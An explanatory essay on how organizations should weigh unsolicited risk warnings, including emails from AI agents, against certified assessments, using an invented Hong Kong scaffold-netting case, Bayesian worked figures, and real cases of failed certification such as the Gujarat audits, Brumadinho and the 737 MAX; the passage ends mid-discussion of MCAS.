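# Why organizations dismiss outside risk warnings, including those from AI, when a certified assessment says otherwise

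## What a certificate says and what an outside warning says

Organizations responsible for something dangerous seldom judge its safety on their own. They rely on certified assessments, which are formal judgements by an authorised person or body that something meets a stated standard. Examples include a laboratory's test certificate, an inspection report and an audit opinion. Sometimes a contrary warning comes from a source that the organization did not ask and does not employ for that purpose. Neighbours, journalists and engineers at other firms have long given such warnings, and AI systems now do too. The organization then has to decide how much attention to give the warning when it already holds a valid document that contradicts it.

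The example used throughout is invented. A housing authority is repairing the outside walls of a twenty-storey block of flats while tenants still live there. Its contractor has put up scaffolding and wrapped it in 600 sheets of plastic netting to catch falling debris. In March, before the netting went up, an accredited laboratory tested samples and reported that they met the fire standard. The authority's building safety manager read the report, filed it and gave the sign-off, which is the decision to proceed.

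In September an email arrives from an AI agent, an AI system that answers questions and can also take actions such as searching, running programs and sending messages. The agent has read the tender documents, the purchase records on the authority's website and some photographs that tenants posted online. According to the email, the netting on the upper floors is probably flammable, because its weave does not match the product in the purchase records. Nobody at the authority has heard of the sender. The certificate is in date, and the manager does not know whether the netting would burn.

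### What the certificate covers

The paperwork in the example follows the rules for scaffold netting that Hong Kong's building regulator issued in December 2025, a month after the deadly fire at the Wang Fuk Court housing estate. Under the Buildings Department's *Fire Retardant Performance of Protective Nets, Screens, Tarpaulins and Plastic Sheeting*, the contractor first gets a test report from the supplier showing the manufacturer, place of origin, fire standard, test method and result. On an occupied building, the contractor then takes its own samples before any netting goes up. A third party, such as a notary or someone acting for the flat owners, chooses the random sampling method. The contractor takes pieces of at least 1.8 by 2 metres, no more than one from each sheet, and films the sampling from start to finish. A lot of between 501 and 1,200 sheets needs 32 samples. A government-designated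 laboratory tests them, and if any sample fails, the entire lot is ruled out.

What the housing authority has on file therefore supports a narrow statement: 32 pieces from one lot passed one named test in March.

A laboratory's test results cover only the items it tested. In *42.1 Question on Reporting*, European Accreditation says a laboratory may not leave out the sentence stating this limit, even if the customer agrees in writing, because a reader might otherwise take the report as approval of a whole batch. A2LA, an American body that accredits laboratories, described in April 2026 how some customers ask a laboratory to add new model numbers to an old report, sometimes years after the test. Accreditation gives the laboratory no authority to decide that an untested product is similar enough to the tested one. The manufacturer has to justify that claim, or a certification body has to assess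 it. The laboratory also doesn't vouch for what the customer tells it. NIST (2018), the American measurement institute, notes in a summary of the reporting rules that the laboratory should make clear when its results apply to the sample as received.

The regulator's sampling rule extends the test result from 32 pieces to all 600 sheets, and that inference is probabilistic. If 30 of the 600 sheets were flammable, a random sample of 32 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. If the contractor replaced some torn sheets in July with netting from another lot, the March report doesn't cover the replacements.

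A pass also depends on which standard is used. Hong Kong accepts three for nets (one Chinese, one British, one American), and the Chinese one changed on 1 September 2026. The Buildings Department's circular letter *GB 5725-2025 “Fall protection – Safety nets”* (2026) requires contractors to confirm when the nets were made, because that date determines which version the laboratory applies. A net that meets a standard can still burn, as the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong scaffold net sample ignites despite passing safety standards* reports of one sample.

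Netting can lose its fire resistance with age and through work on the site, so the Buildings Department requires fresh sampling at least every 12 months. A certificate from March is still valid in September in the sense that the next test is not yet due, but nobody has tested the netting since March.

### Tests, inspections, audits and risk assessments

People use the word "certificate" loosely for documents based on quite different kinds of work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Strictly speaking, the netting report records only a test. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes certification as a separate service in which an independent body gives written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements.

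The firm that makes or uses a material normally orders and pays for the tests. For Hong Kong's netting, that firm is the contractor. Lo and Lin report in *Small Hong Kong firms struggling with scaffold net safety costs* that a leading contractor has asked the industry's watchdog to help small firms buy approved nets more cheaply because of the expense.

An inspector examines the thing itself and compares it with requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. Inspection bodies work for private clients, their own parent organizations or regulators, according to the current standard for such bodies, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026). It requires all of them to be impartial but allows different degrees of independence. The standard now defines the client as whoever requests the inspection, an addition listed in *Specific Accreditation Guidance ISO IEC 17020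 2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditation body NATA. The client usually pays, and may not live behind the scaffolding. An inspector who walked the scaffold in September would see the netting as it hangs, which the laboratory never did, but probably couldn't tell by eye whether it burns.

An audit opinion on a company's accounts is even less like a measurement. Management prepares the accounts, and an auditor paid by the company gives an opinion on whether they are free of errors large enough to influence a reader's economic decisions. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance". *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2023), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, describes this assurance as high but not absolute, because most of the evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". The opinion is not an assurance that the company will survive or that its managers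 run it well.

A risk assessment examines what could go wrong and whether the precautions are adequate. English law requires a "Responsible Person" to have one for fire. This is usually the employer or whoever controls the building, and is often a company. The Responsible Person may carry out the assessment, if competent, or hire an assessor, but remains liable either way. Under *A guide for persons with duties under fire safety legislation* (2023), published by the UK government, both commit an offence if an inadequate assessment puts people at risk of death or serious injury. The Responsible Person must also review the assessment whenever there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, and an outsider's warning could in principle provide such a reason.

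Risk assessments also have limits. The Institution of Fire Engineers' *Housing fire risk assessment in the era of BS 9792:2025* stresses that assessing a residential building depends more on professional judgement than on a checklist, and that the assessment does not replace a specialist appraisal of how the external walls would behave in a fire. An authority can therefore have a sound fire risk assessment but no appraisal of the external walls.

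The trade also sorts assessors by their stake in the result, using ISO/IEC's terms. A "first-party" activity is the provider's own check on its product, even if a consultant under the provider's control does it. "Second-party" covers buyers, users and those who represent their interests, including regulators that protect the public. A "third party" is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Hong Kong's netting goes through checks that roughly match all three types. RTHK's *CIC starts distributing new fire-retardant nets* (2026) lists checks by the manufacturer, tests by an independent laboratory on delivery, and random inspections by the Buildings Department once the nets are up.

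### What the email lacks

The AI agent in the example may be as independent of the contractor as the laboratory is, but no law, contract or regulator gave it a mandate to examine the netting, so it had no right of access. It had to rely on public information, whereas the laboratory had the material itself.

The emailed warning also has no known author. Under the Hong Kong rules, by contrast, the laboratory digitally signs its report so that readers can confirm where it came from. The contractor and the third party who chose the sampling method sign the sample sheet by name, and the contractor's notice to the regulator carries a printed warning that a false declaration can lead to legal action. The manager cannot tell whether the person behind the email is a careful engineer, a rival contractor, a prankster, or an operator who does not know that the agent sent it.

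The sample sheet has boxes for the lot number, the date and time of sampling, the manufacturer and the size of the piece, but an email can leave out all of this. If the agent did not give the side of the building or the dates of the photographs, the manager cannot quickly compare its claim with the certificate to see where they differ.

Last, nobody has to answer an outside warning. Every laboratory result on Hong Kong's netting goes to the Buildings Department, pass or fail. If one of the department's own samples fails, the department will order work to stop and the netting to be removed. A stranger's email may lead to no action. Tenants can often use a complaints procedure, but the agent is not a tenant, and a manager who deletes its message may well break no rule.

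Despite these differences, the certificate and the email do not strictly contradict each other. The laboratory reported on samples in March, and the agent's claim is about the netting on the upper floors in September. If that netting came from a different lot, both are right.

### Three routes for an AI warning

An AI system's warning can reach the authority through a person. A tenant might give a chatbot the photographs and the tender documents, read in its reply that the netting looks wrong, and write to the authority under her own name, perhaps without mentioning the chatbot. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council in Wales is already receiving a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints.

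The authority's own AI might also flag the netting. If the authority had bought a program that compares site photographs with purchase records, it would have chosen the system, could adjust the settings, and would presumably have assigned someone to read the output.

An AI agent may also contact an outsider unasked, as in the example. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier printed two messages he had received from senders that identified themselves as autonomous AI agents. One sender remarked that websites offer no channel for a bot that wants a label.

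The warnings discussed here are the tenant's forwarded finding and the agent's unasked email. An alert from an organization's own system is not an unsolicited warning, but research on how staff respond to such alerts helps explain what happens to unsolicited ones.

### Counting right and wrong warnings

Whether a recipient does well to act on such messages depends partly on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is before anyone considers a warning or a certificate. In an invented example, 200 building sites each have a valid fire certificate for their netting, but the netting on 4 of them is flammable, so the base rate is 2 per cent. An AI agent looks at public material on all 200 sites and sends warnings about 12.

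| | Agent sends a warning | Agent sends no warning | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting is flammable | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Netting is sound | 9 | 187 | 196 |
| All sites | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The 9 warnings about netting that was sound are false alarms. The flammable site that the agent did not flag is a missed danger, a real hazard that a check fails to catch. The certificates missed all 4 dangers, including this one. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent.

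Most of the agent's warnings are wrong because sound sites are so much more common than flammable ones. The 25 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure the agent's skill alone. The agent did respectable work from photographs, catching three of the four flammable sites and raising a false alarm on fewer than one in twenty of the sound ones. If 40 of the 200 sites had flammable netting and the agent's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, it would send about 37 warnings and be right in 30 of them, a positive predictive value of about 81 per cent.

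A housing authority that has received one warning email doesn't have the figures in a table like this. It can estimate the positive predictive value only by investigating the warnings it receives and counting how many are correct. Dangers that nobody warned about are missing from that count until a later test or a fire reveals them.

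## How much a certificate should count against a warning

The manager can treat both documents as evidence instead of believing one and disbelieving the other. Each changes the probability that the netting is flammable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Every piece of evidence also has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. For a certificate and a warning together:

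posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the certificate × likelihood ratio of the warning

The prior odds come from the base rate. The posterior odds are what the manager should believe after considering both documents.

Suppose that 5% of sites like this one have flammable netting, and that a passing certificate exists for 98% of sound netting and 40% of flammable netting. The certificate's likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 98, or about 0.41, and the risk falls from 5% to about 2%. Now suppose the email comes from a careful sender, who warns about 60% of flammable sites and 5% of sound ones. That ratio is 12, and the risk rises to about 20%. A careless sender who warns about 30% of flammable sites and 25% of sound ones has a ratio of only 1.2, which leaves the risk near 2.5%. The same figures for 1,000 sites:

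| | Flammable | Sound | Share flammable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passing certificate | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |
| Passing certificate, careful sender warns | 12 | 47 | 20% |
| Passing certificate, careless sender warns | 6 | 233 | 2.5% |

Even the careful sender is wrong four times out of five, but the email still raises the estimated risk roughly tenfold. To cancel that warning, the certificate would need a likelihood ratio of one twelfth, which means only about 8% of flammable netting would have a pass. The careless sender's warning gives the manager little information because 30% is so close to 25%. Someone who warned about every site would catch all the flammable netting but give the manager no information.

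All these figures are invented. The 40% includes forged and misapplied certificates as well as honest laboratory errors, and other kinds of checks have missed more. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that investigators re-inspected 240 New York public housing flats that maintenance workers had recently visited and found that over half had deficiencies the workers should have caught. A sender's photographs can provide real evidence about netting. *It could send several hundred people to their deaths*, the journalist Peter Apps's (2026) account of the Wang Fuk Court inquiry report, describes the netting without fire retardant as a paler green than the rest.

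The base rate depends heavily on which sites the manager counts as similar. By late January 2026, Hong Kong inspectors had visited 322 buildings under major repair and found 13 of them, or 4%, breaking fire safety rules, according to the Hong Kong Buildings Department's *Buildings Department reminds industry to comply with new sampling and testing mechanism*. Those inspections covered fire barriers and combustible boards over windows, not netting. New York's inspectors found violations at 14% of 705 building sites, according to Elevator World's *NYC DOB Announces Jobsite Safety Sweep Results* (2026). If the manager started from 14% instead of 5%, the same certificate and careful warning would leave the risk at about 44%.

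### Independence and rival experts

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the warning and the certificate are conditionally independent. The sender must be as likely to warn about a flammable site with a certificate as about one without, and the same must hold for sound sites. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the formula, cautions that multiple pieces of evidence may not meet this condition.

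The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A supplier who forges a certificate may also choose netting that looks right. If the careful sender then spots only 30% of the flammable sites with certificates, the risk after the email is about 11%. A contractor who swaps some sheets after an honest test leaves a valid certificate but a visible mismatch. If the sender spots 80% of such cases, the risk is about 26%.

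Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which someone hears conflicting opinions from two experts. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, argues that the listener should try to update on the evidence each expert had, and that the result depends on how the experts are related. For the manager, this means asking what each source examined. The laboratory examined 32 pieces of netting in March, and the agent examined photographs and purchase records in September. Averaging their conclusions would ignore this difference in evidence.

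Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts without being able to judge the subject: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records. The laboratory has much stronger credentials than the source of the warning. Its interests are less clear, because the contractor ordered and paid for the test. In research on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

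The agent's argument may be easier to assess than its expertise. Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, whose truth a layperson cannot judge, from "exoteric" ones, which a layperson can. Whether the netting resists fire is esoteric, but the manager can at least compare the weave in a photograph with the product in the purchase records. Esoteric statements can also become exoteric. In Goldman's example, only an expert can assess the prediction of an eclipse in advance, but anyone can confirm it on the day. He thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence for this reason. A new laboratory test would likewise settle the agent's claim for a manager who knows nothing about textiles.

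### Reading the same report again

Organizations often answer a complaint about a certified product by looking up the certificate. The manager opens the file, finds the pass from March and replies that the netting meets the standard. This gives her no new information about the netting, even though it feels like a check. She already knew that the authority held a passing report, and she would find it in the file whether the netting was flammable or sound. The likelihood ratio of finding it again is exactly 1, so her estimate of the risk should stay the same as it was after she read the email. If she lowers that estimate a second time because of the March report, she counts the same test twice.

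Goldman proves that a listener who already knows one expert's opinion gains nothing from the agreement of a second expert who is just as likely to follow that opinion when it is false as when it is true. He calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector" of the first. Barnett similarly concludes that if the listener should have been certain in advance that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one opinion.

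In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. His objection matters for human followers, who might show some judgement in choosing whom to follow. It is hard to see how it would give any weight to a second look at a filed report, since the wording has not changed since March and nothing that happened to the netting afterwards could have altered it.

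Reading a test report for the first time can produce new evidence. In January 2026 the Hong Kong Buildings Department announced that a contractor on a new building had installed a batch of scaffold nets whose test reports failed to meet the standard (*Buildings Department elaborates media report about scaffold nets*). Anyone who had read those reports and acted on them could have prevented the installation. Comparing a report with something outside the file can also produce new evidence. For instance, the manager might check the lot number against the delivery notes, or send the report to the laboratory and ask whether it is genuine.

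The same argument applies to warnings. Ten emails based on the same tenant's photograph should count for little more than one, unless the later senders examined the photograph critically and might have disagreed.

### When the warning is about the certificate

A certificate is particularly weak evidence against a claim that it is forged, out of date or about another item. Of the 50 flammable sites in the table, 20 have a passing certificate. Suppose that at 15 of them the certificate does not apply to the netting, because someone forged it or hung different sheets, and that at the other 5 the laboratory's samples missed a real fault.

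Before the manager sees any certificate, the risk of an ordinary fault is 3.5% and the risk of flammable netting with the wrong papers is 1.5%. The certificate cuts the first risk to about 0.5%, because most ordinary faults would have failed the test. The second rises slightly, to 1.6%, because a forger always has a certificate to show. The manager can therefore cite the March report against a claim that the product is badly made, but not against a claim that the papers are false. However, a careless sender can easily allege forgery, so the allegation alone doesn't prove it.

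After the Wang Fuk Court fire, it emerged that some netting certificates may have been forged and that others did not cover all the netting in use. Police asked two mainland Chinese testing centres about suspect certificates, and Claims Journal (2025) reports that one had not issued them and the other could not be reached. *Scaffolding nets removed across Hong Kong*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, reports that contractors had also hung cheaper netting without fire resistance beside approved netting to deceive inspectors.

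The manager needs a check that can test the specific allegation. Calling the laboratory can expose a forged report, but it can't show whether the netting on site is the netting that was tested. HKFP's *Buildings Department did not conduct flame tests on Wang Fuk Court* reports an official's testimony to the inquiry that, before the fire, the department checked where certificates came from and whether Hong Kong recognised them, but never tested nets. Those checks could not have revealed that a genuine certificate belonged to different netting.

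If the certificate covers another lot, the manager should stop counting it. The risk then returns to at least the 5% base rate, or about 39% given the careful sender's warning. If the complaint is about the certificate's age, only a new sample will help.

### When a check is worth its cost

The manager can doubt a warning and still have good reason to check it. Believing the careful sender would mean thinking that the netting is probably flammable, and at 20% she shouldn't. Checking requires much less:

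probability that the warning is right × avoidable loss > cost of the check

The avoidable loss is what the authority would save on average by discovering that the netting is flammable. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire reaches the netting before the repairs end. If a fire reached flammable netting, the authority would value the resulting deaths, injuries and destroyed homes at HK$2 billion. The expected loss from leaving flammable netting in place is therefore HK$2 million. Replacing it would cost HK$500,000, so a check that always found the problem would save an average of HK$1.5 million when the netting is flammable.

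No check always finds flammable netting. At Wang Fuk Court, 7 of 20 netting samples (35%) failed, according to Mothership's *Hong Kong orders scaffolding nets across city removed* (2025). If 35% of a building's netting is flammable, one random sample misses it 65% of the time, but six samples all miss it only about 8% of the time. If we assume the check finds flammable netting 90% of the time, to allow for a few other errors, the avoidable loss is HK$1.35 million.

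If the sender is careless, the warning has a 2.5% chance of being right, and checking it saves an expected HK$34,000. Suppose testing six samples costs HK$20,000, including the workers who cut them from the scaffold. This figure is a guess, but the Hong Kong government's Public Works Laboratories charge between HK$1,430 and HK$13,850 for their listed tests on pipes and soil, according to CEDD, the engineering department that runs them. The laboratories also have a standard form for requesting a burning test on safety nets. At HK$20,000, the check is worth doing even though the warning is almost certainly wrong.

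A cheaper test, such as holding a lighter to the netting, may not be good enough. SGS (2026) says this does not accurately assess fire resistance, though the company sells laboratory tests and so has a financial interest in saying so.

Doctors have a more complete version of the rule. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test first, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. In the netting example, if sound netting never fails the test, the thresholds are about 1.5% and 74%. The careful warning (20%) and the careless one (2.5%) both fall between them, so in either case the manager should order the test and leave the netting up until the result arrives.

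A general theorem supports the advice to check. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, in a standard theory of rational choice, a coherent person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to Hosiasson's 1931 work and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The intuition is that someone who has seen the evidence can still do whatever they would have done without it. However, a test has no value if no result would change the decision.

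Good's proof also requires exact probabilities, which the manager doesn't have. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under plausible theories of how they should decide. The imprecision makes little difference in this case, because even if the manager can say only that the risk is between 2% and 20%, the whole range lies between the two thresholds.

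### Thousands of messages

An authority that receives thousands of warnings may be unable to check them all, even if each check would be worthwhile on its own. If 2,000 emails like the careless sender's arrive in a year and sampling takes 16 hours of staff time per site, the work would occupy about 18 full-time employees. Laboratory capacity can also be limited. When Hong Kong announced compulsory netting tests, the development secretary said few laboratories offered the service because there was "no market", according to RTHK's *Mandatory to test scaffold nets before installation* (2025). The Standard's *Govt rolls out new citywide scaffolding net testing regime* reports that the government was aiming for results within a week of sampling.

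The authority should then rank messages by the expected loss that an hour of work would avoid. For four invented messages, the ranking is:

| Message and check | Chance it is right | Loss avoided if right | Hours | Expected loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless sender alleges forgery; phone the laboratory | 1% | HK$1.5 million | 0.5 | HK$30,000 |
| Careful sender alleges flammable netting; take samples | 20% | HK$1.35 million | 16 | HK$17,000 |
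| Tenant reports a broken stair light; send someone to look | 80% | HK$4,000 | 1 | HK$3,200 |
| Careless sender alleges flammable netting; take samples | 2.5% | HK$1.35 million | 16 | HK$2,100 |

The least likely claim comes first because a phone call can settle it in half an hour. The careless claim about flammable netting comes last. If the authority has enough reports like the one about the stair light to fill its staff's time, spending 16 hours on samples means giving up about HK$51,000 of other benefits. Adding that to the HK$20,000 cost of the test raises the lower threshold from 1.5% to just over 5%, so only the careful warning still justifies a test.

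To estimate how likely a sender's warnings are to be right for this ranking, the authority could test 20 sites chosen at random from the 2,000 emails. If one warning in five were right, a perfect test would have only about a 1% chance of finding no flammable netting at any of them. Twenty clean results would be a good reason to move that sender's other messages down the list. If the authority ignored every message from the start, it couldn't tell a careless sender from a careful one.

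### When dismissal is right

Dismissing a warning is often reasonable. The photographs may show netting that the contractor has already removed, or someone may have tested the same sheets last week. The email may repeat a warning that the authority has already investigated. If the contractor is taking the scaffolding down tomorrow, laboratory results will come too late to matter. The check may also cost too much given how likely and how serious the danger is. In an overloaded office, even a worthwhile check may have to wait until more valuable ones are done. A manager who dismisses a warning for any of these reasons may occasionally miss a real danger without having made a bad decision.

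The weakness of the warning is a less convincing reason not to test. A worthless email has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the risk at the 2.1% implied by the certificate. That is already above the 1.5% at which a HK$20,000 test becomes worthwhile if staff have time to do it. On these figures, the authority should have sampled the installed netting before it received any warning, as Hong Kong's regulator now does at random. The email could bring the risk below 1.5% only if it were evidence that the netting was safe, which would require a sender who warned about safe sites more often than flammable ones. Such senders are presumably rare. A manager who refuses a cheap test must therefore think a fire is very unlikely, think the staff have more urgent work, or have a reason unrelated to the netting.

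## How certified assessments come to be wrong

The netting calculations assumed that 40% of flammable netting has a passing certificate. In a real trade, the share depends on how the certificates are produced. Few people know the share, because measuring it requires repeating the assessments independently. Researchers did this for factories in western India and also tested a way to reduce the share.

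### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own certified audit firm. Audit teams need specified degrees, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certification. But control plants in the study described below paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were apparently writing down some readings without taking them.

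*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

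Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced visits, or back-checks, to some control plants to check the ordinary auditors' readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

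The results for all the pollutants together were:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about four fifths of the false passes. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, about 65% of the readings that broke the limit received a pass under the ordinary system, and about 14% did under the reformed one. These shares are also rough likelihood ratios for a pass. A pass from an auditor the plant had hired was thus weaker evidence than the invented netting certificate, whose ratio was 0.41, while a pass under the reformed system was considerably stronger.

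Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than those in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference between the groups, and capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduced it to 0.14 standard deviations.

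The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments mattered. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Strobl and Xia (2011) found similar evidence in finance. They compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

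An honest assessor can still be biased towards the client. The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, a manager can't rule out bias by establishing that the assessor is honest.

### Good tests of the wrong thing

Even an independent and competent assessor may test something different from what people end up living with. In Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates in advance, even under the reformed system, and could have run their filters harder on those days. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to American regulators that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted. The maker of most of the insulation on London's Grenfell Tower added fire-resisting boards to a laboratory test rig without disclosing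 them.

A certificate can also remain in force after the condition it described has changed. Miami-Dade County in Florida used to require a building's first structural recertification after 40 years. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats completed in 1981, collapsed in June 2021 while its owners were preparing for that review, and 98 people died. The building could become dangerous without anyone breaking the recertification rule, because its concrete deteriorated within the 40-year interval.

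Sometimes a certified assessment is wrong because the standard leaves out the hazard. When the *Titanic* sailed in 1912, British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, and the top category was 10,000 tons and above. The *Titanic* was more than four times that size. The rules required 16 boats and it carried 20, which had room for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. Even a stricter or independent inspector who checked the ship against the rules would have been correct to pass it.

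A certificate can be wrong without any mistake by an assessor if it is forged, as some of the Hong Kong netting certificates are suspected to have been. The auditors of the German payments company Wirecard accepted documents for bank balances that did not exist. Calling the supposed issuer is a useful check only if the phone number comes from somewhere other than the document.

These routes often combine. In the two cases that follow, the assessed company had influence over the assessors, the evidence had gaps, and some of the people involved knew about the gaps.

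### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine, near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, collapsed and killed 270 people. The dam held back tailings, the wet, sandy waste left after a mine separates out the ore. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, to assess it. Four months before the collapse, the subsidiary certified that the dam was stable, as the legal campaign group ECCHR recounts in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees*.

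The mine's owners had built the dam in stages by the "upstream" method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on tailings already in place. This is cheap, but it means the wall depends partly on the waste behind it for support. Loose, wet tailings can liquefy when disturbed, meaning they suddenly lose most of their strength and flow like a liquid.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a factor of safety, which is the strength available divided by the strength needed to keep the slope standing. At 1.0, the dam is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's auditors calculated a factor of 1.09 for the case in which water cannot drain out of the tailings quickly enough to relieve the pressure. Overestimating the strength by about 9% would therefore have meant that the dam had no margin.

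World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that the calculation depended on unreliable readings of water pressure inside the dam. None of the inclinometers, which detect sideways movement, had been installed correctly. The auditors also had no earthquake analysis and no study of the foundation, so they could not say what might set off liquefaction. They did find that a failure would run from the top of the dam almost to its base, so the whole structure would collapse at once.

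The audit report disclosed many of these problems. According to Insurance Journal, it certified that the dam met the minimum legal requirements, but it also pointed out cracked drainage channels and recommended a new monitoring system. Anyone who read only the declaration that the dam was stable, and not the full report, would have missed how little supported that conclusion.

Brazil's standard left the minimum for this type of analysis to the engineer's judgement. TÜV SÜD's auditors used 1.05, so 1.09 was a pass, but experts whom Vale had convened in 2017 had recommended 1.3. In May 2018, according to an email that Brazilian investigators obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam would probably fall short of 1.3 and that, strictly speaking, they could not sign. Prosecutors also allege that another engineering firm declined to certify the dam that year. If so, Vale got its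 certificate partly because it was free to ask a different firm.

Vale had its own reasons for doubt. Reuters reported in February 2019 that an internal Vale document from October 2018 had put the dam's chance of failure at twice the maximum allowed under the company's guidelines. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, alleging that it had manipulated dam safety audits and misled investors. Vale settled for US$55.9 million without admitting or denying the claims, and the commission agreed not to oppose the dismissal of claims that Vale had acted with fraudulent or reckless intent.

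The criminal courts have not yet decided who was responsible. Hearings in Brazil are scheduled to run until May 2027 (Costa, 2026, *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*), and in April 2026 a higher court restored the case against Vale's former chief executive (Agência Brasil, 2026). Engineers who certified the dam are also due to give evidence in Munich (Nascimento, 2026, *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos*). TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It maintains that its declarations followed the law and technical standards and that the dam was stable when it issued them. In an earlier statement, it said the declaration described the dam's condition when the document went to Vale.

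That defence relies on the limited lifespan of a certificate, and the technical findings partly support it. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, concluded that the tailings liquefied after slow internal deformation and heavy rain had weakened the dam. The instruments had shown no sign of distress beforehand. Iron in the waste had bonded the grains together, making the material stiff but liable to lose its strength suddenly. According to Claims Journal, the panel's chairman told reporters that Vale knew about the high water level but was less aware of this brittleness, which is hard to sample. Vale's lawyers had commissioned the panel to explain the physical causes, not to assign blame.

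The engineers may therefore have been unable to predict the day of the collapse or how sudden it would be, but they could still have seen that 1.09 was a thin margin.

### The 737 MAX's flight control software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX under a procedure that had a built-in conflict of interest. The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than the FAA's smaller staff could, but the makers pay their salaries.

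On 8 March 2017 the FAA approved the first 737 MAX model by granting an amended type certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes that the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967. For a derivative, the manufacturer mainly has to show that the changes are safe.

One change was software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX's larger engines altered how the aircraft handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards. MCAS read a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too large, the software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

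Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. FAA rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, and designed the software to rely on one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds.

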